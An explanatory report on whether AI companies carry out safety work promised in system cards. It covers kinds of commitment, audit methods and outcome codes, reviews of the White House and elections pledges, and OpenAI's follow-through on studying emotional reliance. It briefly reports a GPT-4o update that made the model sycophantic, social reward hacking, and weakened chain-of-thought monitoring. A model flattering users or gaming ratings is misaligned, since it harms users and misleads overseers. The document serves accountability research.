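# Do AI companies carry out the safety work they promise in their model reports?

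## What do AI companies promise in their safety reports?

A system card is the safety report that an AI company publishes with a new model, the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. It describes the tests the company ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta all publish these reports. Most of the text describes the model at release, but companies often mention unfinished work too, such as a risk they want to study further or a protection they are still building. Anyone who checks on that work a year or two later has to start with exactly what the company wrote.

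### System cards, safety frameworks and risk reports

Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (2026) traces these reports to the model card. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card as a short document to accompany a trained model and record details such as its intended use and evaluation data. Samadi compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and argues that companies now also use them to publicly justify releasing a model. The documents have grown accordingly. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 ran to 124 pages, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) runs to more than 200. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, still calls this longer report a "model card".

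The company writes the card and decides its conclusions and plans, but outsiders supply some of the evidence. For OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which covers a model that could hold spoken conversations, more than 100 external red teamers (people who attack a model to find its flaws) tested successive versions, and two independent evaluation groups, METR and Apollo Research, ran their own tests.

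Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release. OpenAI published the GPT-4o card on August 8, 2024, when a text-only version of the model was already in use. Both companies have also revised cards after publication. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, 2026, and had logged six changes by the end of that month, one of which expanded the explanation of what its alignment tests could not show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a log of corrections from two days after release. Anyone who quotes a promise from a card should therefore note the date of the version.

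A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework and Meta its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The policy applies to one model after another, and each model's card records how the company applied it. Some of the firmest language in a card comes from this policy. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers a version of ChatGPT that operates a web browser and other tools for the user, OpenAI wrote that its framework "commits us to track and mitigate the risk of severe harm". OpenAI often used weaker wording for its plans for the product itself, such as "we intend to" and "we may revisit this".

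A promise about one model can appear in any of several documents. Anthropic periodically assesses the overall risk from all its models in a risk report, which it publishes separately from the cards for individual models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models and actions as of July 15, and includes sections headed "Limitations" and "Looking forward" as well as a list of changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Each new card explains whether its model changes the assessment in the latest risk report. Samadi found that Google DeepMind spread its public case for Gemini 3 Pro across a brief model card, a longer framework report and a supplement on methods.

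### Where the promises sit, and four kinds of them

The closing section of a safety report is a poor guide to what the company promises. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), on a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, ends with a section called "Conclusion and Next Steps" that contains no next steps, only a few sentences on the tool's purpose and risk rating. OpenAI put its plans in the body of the card, next to the problems they address, which include hidden instructions in web pages, privacy, biological weapons and persuasion. In the GPT-4o card, plans appear under known limitations and societal impacts as well as in the closing section.

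A commitment is a published statement that the company itself will do something in future, however strong or weak its wording. Some sentences that look like plans don't meet this definition. At the end of the GPT-4o card, OpenAI wrote that it hoped the card would encourage further exploration of various risks, which was an invitation for other people to do the work. Elsewhere in the card, it wrote that future research "must" deepen understanding of under-represented languages, but didn't name who would do that research. The commitments in these documents fall into four kinds.

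- An **announced study** is a commitment to investigate a risk or to develop a new test. A model that browses the web can look up the answers to published test questions, so OpenAI said in the deep research card that it was investing in new tests free of that problem. Its sentence in the GPT-4o card on studying users' emotional reliance belongs here too.
- A **promised safeguard** is a commitment to add, strengthen or keep a protection in a product or inside the company. Deep research can gather scattered facts about a private person into a profile, and OpenAI wrote that it would "continue to strengthen our mitigations as we learn more" about how people used it.
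- A **monitoring pledge** is a commitment to keep observing, testing or reporting after release. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI undertook to look for abuse through automated and human review.
- A **conditional commitment** takes effect only if something happens, such as a model passing a danger threshold. Under the framework in force for GPT-4o, OpenAI would not deploy a model above the high-risk threshold until mitigations had brought its score down to medium.

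GPT-4o received a medium risk rating because of a marginal result for written persuasion. It never met the condition for being held back, so its release doesn't show whether OpenAI would have held it back if it had.

A single sentence can contain more than one kind of promise. OpenAI wrote in the Astra card that it continues to monitor certain categories of harmful request after launch and will adjust safeguards "as appropriate". This combines a monitoring pledge with a promised safeguard, and a company could easily keep one and neglect the other.

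### How firm is the wording?

Commitments also differ in how firmly they bind the company. In the loosest, a company describes something it is already doing, while in the firmest it names a result and a time. OpenAI made a firm commitment in *Path to Astra*, a post it published shortly before a model's release, when it said it would share more details of its safety, security and alignment tests in the model's system card at launch.

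| Wording | Example | What a reader can check later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We are investing in …" | OpenAI on harder tests for biological risk, deep research card | Whether anything on the subject has appeared. Silence proves nothing, since the work may be going on unseen. |
| "We intend to …" | OpenAI on tracking how well its mitigations work, ChatGPT agent card | Whether the company has reported doing it. With no date, it is never late. |
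| "We will …", with no date | OpenAI on continuing to monitor and update mitigations, GPT-4o card | Whether the activity goes on, so far as outsiders can see it. |
| "We plan to … in the coming months" | OpenAI on its approach to monitoring, Astra card | Whether anything appeared after a fair wait. The reader has to pick the deadline. |
| A named result by a set time | OpenAI on test details in the card at launch | Yes or no, on a known day. |

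The last row could be settled without research, because the Astra card appeared on the day of release with long sections on robustness, alignment and monitoring. The row above it is harder to settle because its deadline is only "the coming months". That period began in September 2026, and three months later a critic could say the plan was due, while the company could fairly reply that it was not.

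How firmly a promise is worded matters less than the order of the table suggests. In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI wrote, "We will continue to monitor and update mitigations in accordance with the evolving landscape", which is firm but so vague that an outsider could hardly tell if the company failed to do it. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI wrote only that it planned to stop publishing an older set of test results "in the near future" and to publish a harder set instead, but that plan is specific enough that readers can check later cards to see whether the company carried it out.

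A promise can describe active work without making clear what the company is trying to fix. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reported that the model gave over-optimistic plans and guessed at figures when experts tested its knowledge of biological weapons. It added that these faults might be worse in the special version used for such testing, which lacks the usual safety training, and wrote that it was "actively pursuing remedies to this limitation". The limitation could be the model's poor judgement or the unrepresentative test version. These call for different remedies, so a later reader would not know which one to look for.

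A conditional commitment also needs a clear trigger. The GPT-4o rule had one, a named level on a scale of risk at which deployment stops. OpenAI scores its own model, which leaves it some discretion, but outsiders can at least compare the published score with the rule. In the Astra card, OpenAI wrote that it would not accept a further decline in its ability to monitor the model "beyond a limit", unless it had new ways to show that the model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It gave no figure for the limit in that passage. Without one, outsiders can't tell when the commitment takes effect or whether the company has kept it.

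Companies also word some statements so that they can do less later. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT agent's memory at launch so that attackers could not trick the agent into leaking what it remembered about a user, but added that it might revisit this. The protection was real and easy to verify at launch, but OpenAI warned readers that it might not last.

### Releasing a model with a known gap

These statements matter mainly because companies often make them about weaknesses they have found but not fixed, in models they are releasing anyway.

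OpenAI checks its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text a model produces while it works through a task. This check was less reliable for Astra than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI said so in the seven main points at the top of the Astra card and in its shorter *Safety overview* (2026). It said that it was continuing to investigate, set the unquantified limit described above, and planned to share more. In the next paragraph, it justified releasing the model on the grounds that, in its alignment tests, Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect security and safety restrictions. But six days later OpenAI added to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The case for release therefore depends partly on the promised investigation, which is meant to cover what the tests leave open.

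For GPT-4o, OpenAI listed risks for which protections were "nascent or still in development". One was that background noise, echoes and interruptions seemed to weaken the model's safety behaviour in spoken conversation, though the evidence was anecdotal. In the meantime, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which forbid deception and the circumvention of safeguards, and to its enforcement of them. In the deep research card, OpenAI judged that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and expected them to reach that point soon. It said it was increasing its investments in safeguards to prepare.

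According to Samadi, Meta reported that its model Muse Spark probably reached the company's high-risk category for chemistry and biology before safeguards were added, and judged the remaining risk acceptable with them in place. That judgment holds only as long as the safeguards work, so it too depends on monitoring after release.

Companies sometimes have good reason to leave safety work until after release, because some questions can't be answered earlier. One example is how people's habits change over a year of talking to a model. OpenAI acknowledged this in the GPT-4o system card when it called for study over longer periods and among more varied users. But if the later work is never done, part of the justification for releasing the model no longer holds, even though people are still using it.

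### Is an intention a promise?

A company could object that it never promised to study something, only wrote that it intended to, and that it did intend to at the time. In ordinary speech, a listener can fairly complain when someone who said "I promise to come" stays at home, but not when the person only said "I intend to come."

The objection has real force in research, because sensible plans change as people learn more. One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic came to doubt that a good score meant the designs would work biologically, and announced in the Fable 5.1 card that it intends to drop the test. If it had promised to report that score with every model, keeping the promise would have meant publishing a result it no longer trusted. Also, if outsiders treat every stated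 intention as a binding promise, company lawyers may remove the intentions, and perhaps the admitted gaps too, which would leave readers knowing less. This is a guess, but a plausible one.

People rely on companies' statements about planned safety work, and companies write them for that purpose. A model's system card is part of the public argument for its release. OpenAI presented the GPT-4o card as consistent with its voluntary commitments to the White House. Regulators also have an interest, now that California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI bear on how companies assess and reduce risk. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for the two. A company also benefits from such a statement immediately, because an admitted weakness looks less alarming when the company says it will study it. The company could have written "we have no plans to study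 this" instead.

There is a strong case for letting companies depart from their stated plans, but a much weaker one for letting them do so without saying what became of those plans. When Anthropic changed its plan for the DNA test, it announced the change in advance, gave its reason and published the result one more time. It is therefore best to count a stated intention as a commitment, record its wording alongside it, and judge a change the company explains publicly differently from one it never mentions.

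A company would need only a few sentences to report whether it did what it said it would, and frequent model releases give it regular chances to do so. Anthropic published the Fable 5 card on June 9, 2026 and the Fable 5.1 card on September 1, then released the next model on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The same pace makes it easy to forget old intentions. Even the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards at length, now concentrates on what is new in each one, as he explains at the start of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

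## How can an outsider check whether a promise was kept?

Unless a company reports on its own past promises, an outsider has to list the promises in its old system cards and look for each one in what the company published later. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a systematic audit of this kind across several companies' system cards. But researchers have done similar work on other pledges, and most of their method carries over. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reviewed an industry pledge on election disinformation in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

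### Listing the promises

An auditor first sets a rule for choosing documents, before reading any of them. The rule might be to include every system card that five named companies published for a major model in 2025, in the version online on release day. Without a rule, people tend to collect the promises they remember, which are mostly the broken ones.

*Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, is openly a collection of inconsistent statements and broken promises. It can show that companies break promises but not how often, because it leaves out the ones they kept. Some entries don't involve promises. In one, ControlAI contrasts a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years with lobbying against the enforcement of safety standards in California. The two may be inconsistent, but Amodei's warning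 was a forecast and didn't commit Anthropic to anything.

Next, the auditor reads the whole card and extracts every statement about what the company itself will do. Searching for words such as "will", "plan", "intend" and "continue" helps to catch any statements missed in the reading. For each statement, the auditor records the exact words, the date of the version, the kind of commitment and the firmness of the wording. Firmness can affect the verdict. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025, method appendix) judged companies more strictly where the pledge used binding language than where it only gave examples of what they might do.

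A sentence that promises two things needs two entries. One White House commitment asked companies to empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children, and Wang and colleagues split it into four yes-or-no questions. Splitting promises also changes how much each one counts. Their final list had seven questions on public reporting and two on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, so public reporting counted three and a half times as much towards a company's total. The average score across the 16 companies was 53% with every question counted equally, but would be 49% with every commitment counted equally.

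### Setting deadlines and looking for evidence

Some promises include a deadline. For the rest, the auditor has to set one before looking for evidence that the company did the work, such as a year for a study or the company's next major model for a change in its testing. Different deadlines would change some of the verdicts, so the auditor should publish its chosen deadlines with the results. A promise of ongoing monitoring has no end date, so the auditor checks it at regular intervals instead.

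The auditor then looks where the promised work ought to appear. A study might appear in a research paper or a later system card, and a safeguard in release notes or help pages. Wang and colleagues collected each company's main documents by hand, then asked Perplexity, an AI search service, a standard question about each company and indicator. They reviewed the pages it linked to and used the service only to supplement their manual search.

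Archived web pages are important because companies edit and remove documents. For example, OpenAI edited its deep research card after publishing it, so readers of only the current version don't see the original promise. Internet platforms often change their terms with little or no direct notice to users, according to Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026), a preliminary study that compared stored versions of those terms. An archived copy proves what a company had on its website on a certain day, but not whether the company did the work it promised.

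It seems better to accept evidence from outside the company and record where it came from. Wang and colleagues accepted only what companies had deliberately published about themselves, arguing that this was fairer because each company could control its own score by choosing what to disclose. That rule suits promises to publish something, but not promises to do something well. For example, Transformer's 2024 news article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* repeated a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o through in one week. An auditor who used only company documents would have to ignore that report when judging a promise of thorough testing.

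An auditor can also ask the company. The Brennan Center wrote to all 27 companies in its review, and 12 replied. A reply can point to work that a search missed, but it is still the company's own account.

### The outcome codes

Each commitment then gets one of seven verdicts.

| Outcome code | When it applies | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept | The company did everything it promised by the due date. | A dated publication or product change that matches the promise. |
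| Kept late | The company did everything it promised, but after the due date. | The same, with both dates. |
| Partly kept | The company did some of what it promised but not the rest. | Proof of the finished part, and a note of what is missing. |
| Changed | The company replaced the promise with a different one. | Both texts with their dates, and any reason the company gave. |
| Dropped | The company withdrew the promise, or plainly failed to do what it said. | A statement, a deletion from a later version, or proof that the promised thing does not exist. |
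| No public evidence | The search did not settle the matter. | A log of where and when the auditor looked. |
| Not yet due | The deadline has not passed, or the condition has not come about. | The deadline or the condition. |

The hardest distinction is between "dropped" and "no public evidence". It depends on whether outsiders could see the promised work if it existed. If a company promised to publish a report by June and still hasn't published it in December, it has broken its promise. If it promised to investigate a risk but never said it would publish anything, the lack of a paper is very weak evidence that it dropped the work.

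If a company doesn't disclose whether it kept a promise, an auditor can give that silence a separate code, and so criticise it without claiming to know the reason for it. Some secrecy is justified, particularly about security, and readers are likely to take "not kept" as an accusation. The argument for counting silence as failure is that the company could easily end the doubt. Wang and colleagues came close to doing this when they gave a company no credit on an indicator if they couldn't find enough public evidence, whatever the reason, which encourages companies to publish more.

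The evidence that a promise was kept can also be strong or weak. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, proposes scoring how well a document supports its safety claims and separately rating confidence in the evidence as high, medium or low. Confidence is low if a claim depends mainly on evidence that is redacted, unspecified or still to come. An auditor can rate confidence in the same way for promises. If OpenAI writes that it has strengthened a safeguard and nobody outside the company has tested it, the auditor can code the promise as kept but note that the only evidence is OpenAI's own statement.

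Samadi's worked example is OpenAI's promise, in its Preparedness Framework, to publish information about its test results for major deployments. Samadi gave it three points out of four for scope, because OpenAI partly decides which deployments are "major". An auditor checking this promise would need to define "major" before looking at which releases had published results. Otherwise, any release without them could be classified as minor.

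Two people should code every commitment separately and then compare their answers. Two members of Wang's team did this for every score and agreed on 363 out of 480, or 76%. Even two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, because there were only two possible answers and about half the final scores were positive. Wang's team attributed many of the disagreements to vague wording in the commitments. With seven codes to choose from, coders would probably disagree more often.

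### A worked example

In this invented example, an auditor has traced 20 commitments by one company, all of them due. The company kept 8 on time and 3 late, changed 2 and dropped 1. The auditor found no public evidence for the other 6. The follow-through rate is the share of due commitments that the company kept, and it depends on how the auditor counts.

| What counts as kept | Out of which commitments | Follow-through rate |
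| --- | --- | --- |
| Only those kept on time | All 20 | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% |
| Those kept on time or late | All 20 | 11 ÷ 20 = 55% |
| Those kept on time or late | The 14 with a known outcome | 11 ÷ 14 = 79% |

A critic could quote 40% and the company 79% without either making an arithmetic error. If late work counts, the true figure is between 55% (if the company did none of the six unknown items) and 85% (if it did all of them).

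The 79% figure is probably too high. It is accurate only if the company kept its untraceable promises as often as the others. But companies have good reason to announce finished work and little reason to announce that they gave up, so the untraceable promises probably include a larger share of abandoned plans. An auditor should therefore publish the number of commitments under each code, not just a percentage.

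Even the full counts give every commitment equal weight. A company could keep eight promises about the layout of its reports, break one about biological weapons, and still look reliable.

### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough audit so far of promises by AI companies. They examined eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and that Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to red-team their models, share information about risks and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each of the 16 companies on them, using company documents available by December 31, 2024. They published a justification for each of the 480 scores.

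The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67% and Apple came last with 13%. xAI has no score because it was not a signatory. Some of the points depended on fine judgements. The system card for OpenAI's o1 model covered many safety problems, but OpenAI lost a point on reporting limitations because the researchers thought the card did not fully describe the model's limitations.

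Of all the commitments, companies scored lowest on average for securing model weights. The paper's abstract puts that average at 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero, but the detailed results put it at 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis software company. The abstract counts it among the companies scoring zero, while the tables give it full marks by default because the researchers decided that it did not develop advanced models. For the same reason, Palantir's total is 37% in one part of the paper and 47% in another.

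Similar defaults explain the highest average score, 92% for watermarks and other ways to show where content came from. Half of the 16 companies made no models that produce sound or images, so they had nothing to watermark and passed by default. The other eight averaged 84%. Coding the companies without such models as "not applicable" would have been clearer than giving them a pass.

The researchers acknowledge that the scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A zero may only mean that a company published nothing, and just one of the eight commitments promised public reporting. A company might guard its model weights well and still score zero because it doesn't describe its defences, perhaps for good reason. The low average for weight security is therefore evidence that companies disclose little about it, but only weak evidence that their security is poor.

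A positive score can mislead too, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Accounts also conflict over OpenAI's rewards for people who report flaws. In 2024, Transformer reported criticism from Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, that the reward programme excluded problems with OpenAI's models even though the White House commitments covered them. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point, saying it had expanded the programme to include them.

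The study also can't show that a pledge caused anything. For that, researchers would need to know what the companies were doing beforehand, or to compare them with similar companies that never signed. All 16 companies passed the indicator for reporting what their models can do, but any company with a product to sell would do that anyway. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed that September. The second group still had more than 15 months to act, so the gap isn't clear evidence that the pledge had an effect. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fit the commitments better. They recommend that companies explain what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it without one.

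### The elections accord

In February 2024, 27 AI companies and online platforms signed the AI Elections Accord, a set of eight commitments on deceptive AI-generated election content. They promised, for example, to detect and label such content and to be open with the public about their policies. A year later, the Brennan Center reviewed what they had reported. The companies had three chances to report: in reply to a letter from US Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, in progress updates for the accord's website that September, and in reply to a request from the Brennan Center in December.

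About 85% of the companies gave Warner at least some information, but fewer than half provided a website update or answered the Brennan Center. Across the three occasions, companies addressed on average about two-thirds of the commitments. The Brennan Center judged from each answer whether the company had met the commitment, had partly met it, or had either not met it or provided no information. It used "not applicable" for cases like the chip designer ARM, which has no platform where it could label content.

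The Brennan Center did not check whether the companies' statements were true, so its ratings describe how fully companies reported. For example, Google received two different ratings for its commitment on public education. Its website update mentioned support for media literacy in general terms and was rated "partly met". Its letter to Warner listed election information panels, €25 million of funding and support for fact-checkers, and was rated "met". The final table used each company's best rating from the three occasions, so one answer with little detail did not lower a company's result.

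"Not met" is also a harsher label than most of the evidence supports. According to the Brennan Center, 65.5% of those ratings were given because a company submitted no report, and the rest because its report didn't address that commitment. Anthropic's reply to Warner covered seven of the eight commitments but not public education, so it was rated "not met" on that one. The company may have done nothing to educate the public, or it may have left that work out of the letter. Still, companies that had promised the public transparency have little ground to object when missing information counts against them.

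### Can readers verify what a model card says?

Often the only evidence that a company kept a promise will be a statement in a later model card. Two studies from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, suggest that readers can confirm only a minority of such statements. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment in 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a project that runs standard tests on language models. Only 38% of the claims were well supported, and 20% had no adequate support. Support was weakest for the safety claims, of which 26% were well supported and 28% were unsubstantiated.

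Most of the largest companies' leading models can't be downloaded from Hugging Face, so Mahule's figures may not apply to their much longer system cards. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined a smaller but more relevant sample of 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Readers could directly verify 21% of the claims using only the information released alongside them. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of how the developers ran their tests, and a lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat the tests.

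Both studies examine what developers say they have already done or found, and neither tracks promises. But they suggest that an auditor of promises will often be able to confirm little more than that a company *said* it had finished a piece of work.

### The running trackers

An audit covers a single point in time, so it goes out of date quickly when companies release models every few months. A few people and groups keep continuous records instead. AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's one-person project, has a page that lists companies' commitments and a scorecard that grades their safety practices. The two are not connected, so a good grade doesn't mean that a company kept its promises. *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post announcing the latest version, describes the scorecard as mostly a collection of information, and in it Stein-Perlman admitted to not feeling great about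 the numbers. When a reader asked why there were so many of them, Stein-Perlman replied that they were better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. Stein-Perlman also planned to keep the commitments page up to date, but that depends on one person's time.

Watchtower, run by an advocacy group called the Midas Project, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher uses it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* to argue that companies evade, ignore or rewrite their rules when these conflict with releasing a model. Watchtower gives an auditor dated leads and often the company's reply, which can save weeks of searching. But because it is designed to catch changes and violations, it is unlikely to include promises that a company quietly keeps, so an auditor can't use it to calculate the share of promises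 kept. Some of its verdicts also depend on disputed readings of a policy, and there is no independent body to settle the disputes.

The same group also checked a pledge that 16 companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish policies on severe risks from their models by February 2025. The Midas Project (2025) checked all 16 when the deadline arrived and found that most had not met every part of the pledge. Because it checked every company that had signed, instead of starting from known failures, this result does give some idea of how often companies fell short.

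Broader report cards attract more attention but are less useful for tracing promises. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of experts graded companies on their overall safety practices. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A company can move up or down such a ranking because of a new policy, a lost safeguard or a change at a rival, so its rank doesn't show whether it kept a particular promise.

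Companies could save outsiders much of this work by keeping such records themselves. Wang and colleagues praise a page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each, and they suggest that other companies do the same. But the researchers would not leave it to companies to judge whether they had kept their promises. Meta, for example, counted its public documents as fulfilling its promise to share information with other companies and governments, while the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond what was already public.

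## Were the announced studies carried out and published?

Announced studies should be the easiest promises to trace, because research normally ends in a dated publication. Two of OpenAI's can be followed through more than a year of public records. The first was about people who become emotionally attached to ChatGPT, and OpenAI published substantial research on it within eight months. The second was about how to measure a model's ability to change people's minds, a risk OpenAI said it wanted to assess better but then stopped rating. Both cases are OpenAI's, so they don't show whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind does any better.

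### The promise to study emotional reliance

During early tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI noticed that some people talked to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. One told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought a human-like voice might strengthen such feelings, and that people might rely too much on a model that completes tasks for them and remembers details about them. In the GPT-4o card of August 2024, it wrote that it intended "to further study the potential for emotional reliance" and how combining voice with the product's other features might affect behaviour. It set no date for either study and didn't promise to publish anything. An auditor who allowed a year would have expected results by August 2025.

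The results of two parallel studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab appeared on March 21, 2025. The first study analyzed real ChatGPT use, which only OpenAI could do because it holds the conversations. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) describe writing 25 classifiers, which are instructions that make a language model answer a narrow question about a conversation. They drew partly on data from the red-teaming of GPT-4o to write them.

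Five of the classifiers look at a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues or dependence. If one of these finds something, the program runs the more specific classifiers linked to it. Twelve of those examine the user's messages, six examine ChatGPT's replies and two examine an exchange between the user and ChatGPT. One checks whether ChatGPT called the user by a pet name such as "honey". No person read the conversations. The researchers published the classifiers' instructions, so others can use them, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis without OpenAI's data.

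The team ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. It also followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, the spoken version of ChatGPT, for three months. Heavy users were those who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. A survey in November 2024 drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 from heavy users and 2,333 from a random sample of people who used the voice mode.

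The joint announcement, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), says this analysis covered "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". That number probably comes from the roughly 36 million separate judgements the classifiers made, since the paper reports just over 3 million conversations.

The second study was a randomised controlled trial, led by MIT, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal conversations, non-personal conversations or conversations on any subject they chose. Participants reported on their loneliness, their contact with other people, their emotional dependence on the chatbot and any problematic use of it.

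### What the two studies answered

The vast majority of conversations contained none of the emotional cues the researchers were looking for. Even among heavy users, only a small group often had emotional conversations, and those users were much more likely to say they considered ChatGPT a friend. In both studies, people who used ChatGPT the most showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported less contact with others.

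The results for voice, the feature that had prompted the promise, were harder to interpret. In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most classifiers detected emotional cues three to ten times as often in spoken conversations as in typed ones. But in the trial, people who typed showed more emotional cues per message than people who spoke. One possible reason is that ordinary users choose whether to speak or type, and those who want company may prefer to speak. Cues were also counted differently. The preliminary analysis marked a whole conversation if it contained even one emotional message, so long conversations were more likely to be marked.

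In the trial, brief use of voice was associated with better well-being, and long daily use with worse well-being. The more engaging voice did no more harm than the neutral voice or text. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness, but also with less dependence and problematic use when people used ChatGPT moderately. Non-personal conversations, such as a discussion of remote work, tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. OpenAI reported the direction of these effects in its announcement but not their size, so readers can't judge from it how much the effects matter in everyday life.

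All the participants used ChatGPT, so the researchers could compare ways of using it but not find out whether people would have been less lonely without it. They also did not assign people to heavy or light use. Heavy use may make people dependent, but people who are already lonely or dependent may also use ChatGPT more. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not establish whether personal factors and duration of use caused the outcomes.

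Four weeks is also short for the long-term research OpenAI called for in the GPT-4o card. The studies covered English conversations with participants in the United States. Both excluded anyone who reported being under 18, so they provide little evidence about teenagers.

OpenAI **kept** its promise to study emotional reliance further, and the evidence is good: a detailed paper, an outside research partner and a reusable set of classifiers. It only **partly kept** its promise to study voice in combination with other features. The trial compared voice with text but didn't vary memory or the ability to complete tasks, which OpenAI had named in the card as possible causes of over-reliance.

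OpenAI also wrote in the same card that the outside partners who helped it test GPT-4o in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba would discuss the findings in more detail, and include other models, in forthcoming research. The partners released a paper on these tests, *Uhura*, in December 2024. The research was the partners' plan and not strictly a commitment by OpenAI. It probably helped that named academics, who had their own reasons to publish, were responsible for the work.

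### Did the findings change ChatGPT in time?

On April 25, 2025, five weeks after the research came out, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns raised by such behaviour. OpenAI said it was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model imitates the user, but that this work had not "yet become part of the deployment process".

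OpenAI's researchers already knew how such a failure could happen. In the introduction to their March paper, Phang and colleagues cited earlier work on "social reward hacking", in which a model exploits social cues such as flattery to get better ratings from users. The April update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

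Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against these favourable results. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI could have run the classifiers on the old and new versions of GPT-4o and compared the results. It had been using them since late 2024, and six of them examined only the model's replies, looking for behaviours such as mirroring. The comparison would have been crude, and a test for emotional reliance might not have caught flattery, but it might have given the worried testers a measurement to support their concerns. Five weeks is a short time, though, to turn a study into a test that can block a release,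 particularly when most of the findings are correlations and the researchers warn against generalising from them.

OpenAI moved faster after this public failure. In May 2025, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and three months later the GPT-5 system card included results from such tests. Work on emotional reliance took longer. OpenAI said that, at an intermediate stage, more than 90 physicians from over 30 countries helped write scoring guides for long and complex conversations. It also said it was setting up an advisory group on mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction.

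The test for emotional reliance appeared in October 2025, in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI compared an updated GPT-5 with the version it had released in August. The updated model responded as OpenAI wanted in 97% of a set of difficult conversations, up from 50% for the August version. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

A year after the GPT-4o card, OpenAI released GPT-5 with a weakness that its own test later exposed. OpenAI chose hard cases for that test, so the 50% score doesn't mean that GPT-5 had been handling half of all emotional conversations badly. The study was on time, but a routine test based on the same concern came more than 14 months after the original promise. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the March research contributed to that test and how much the April failure did.

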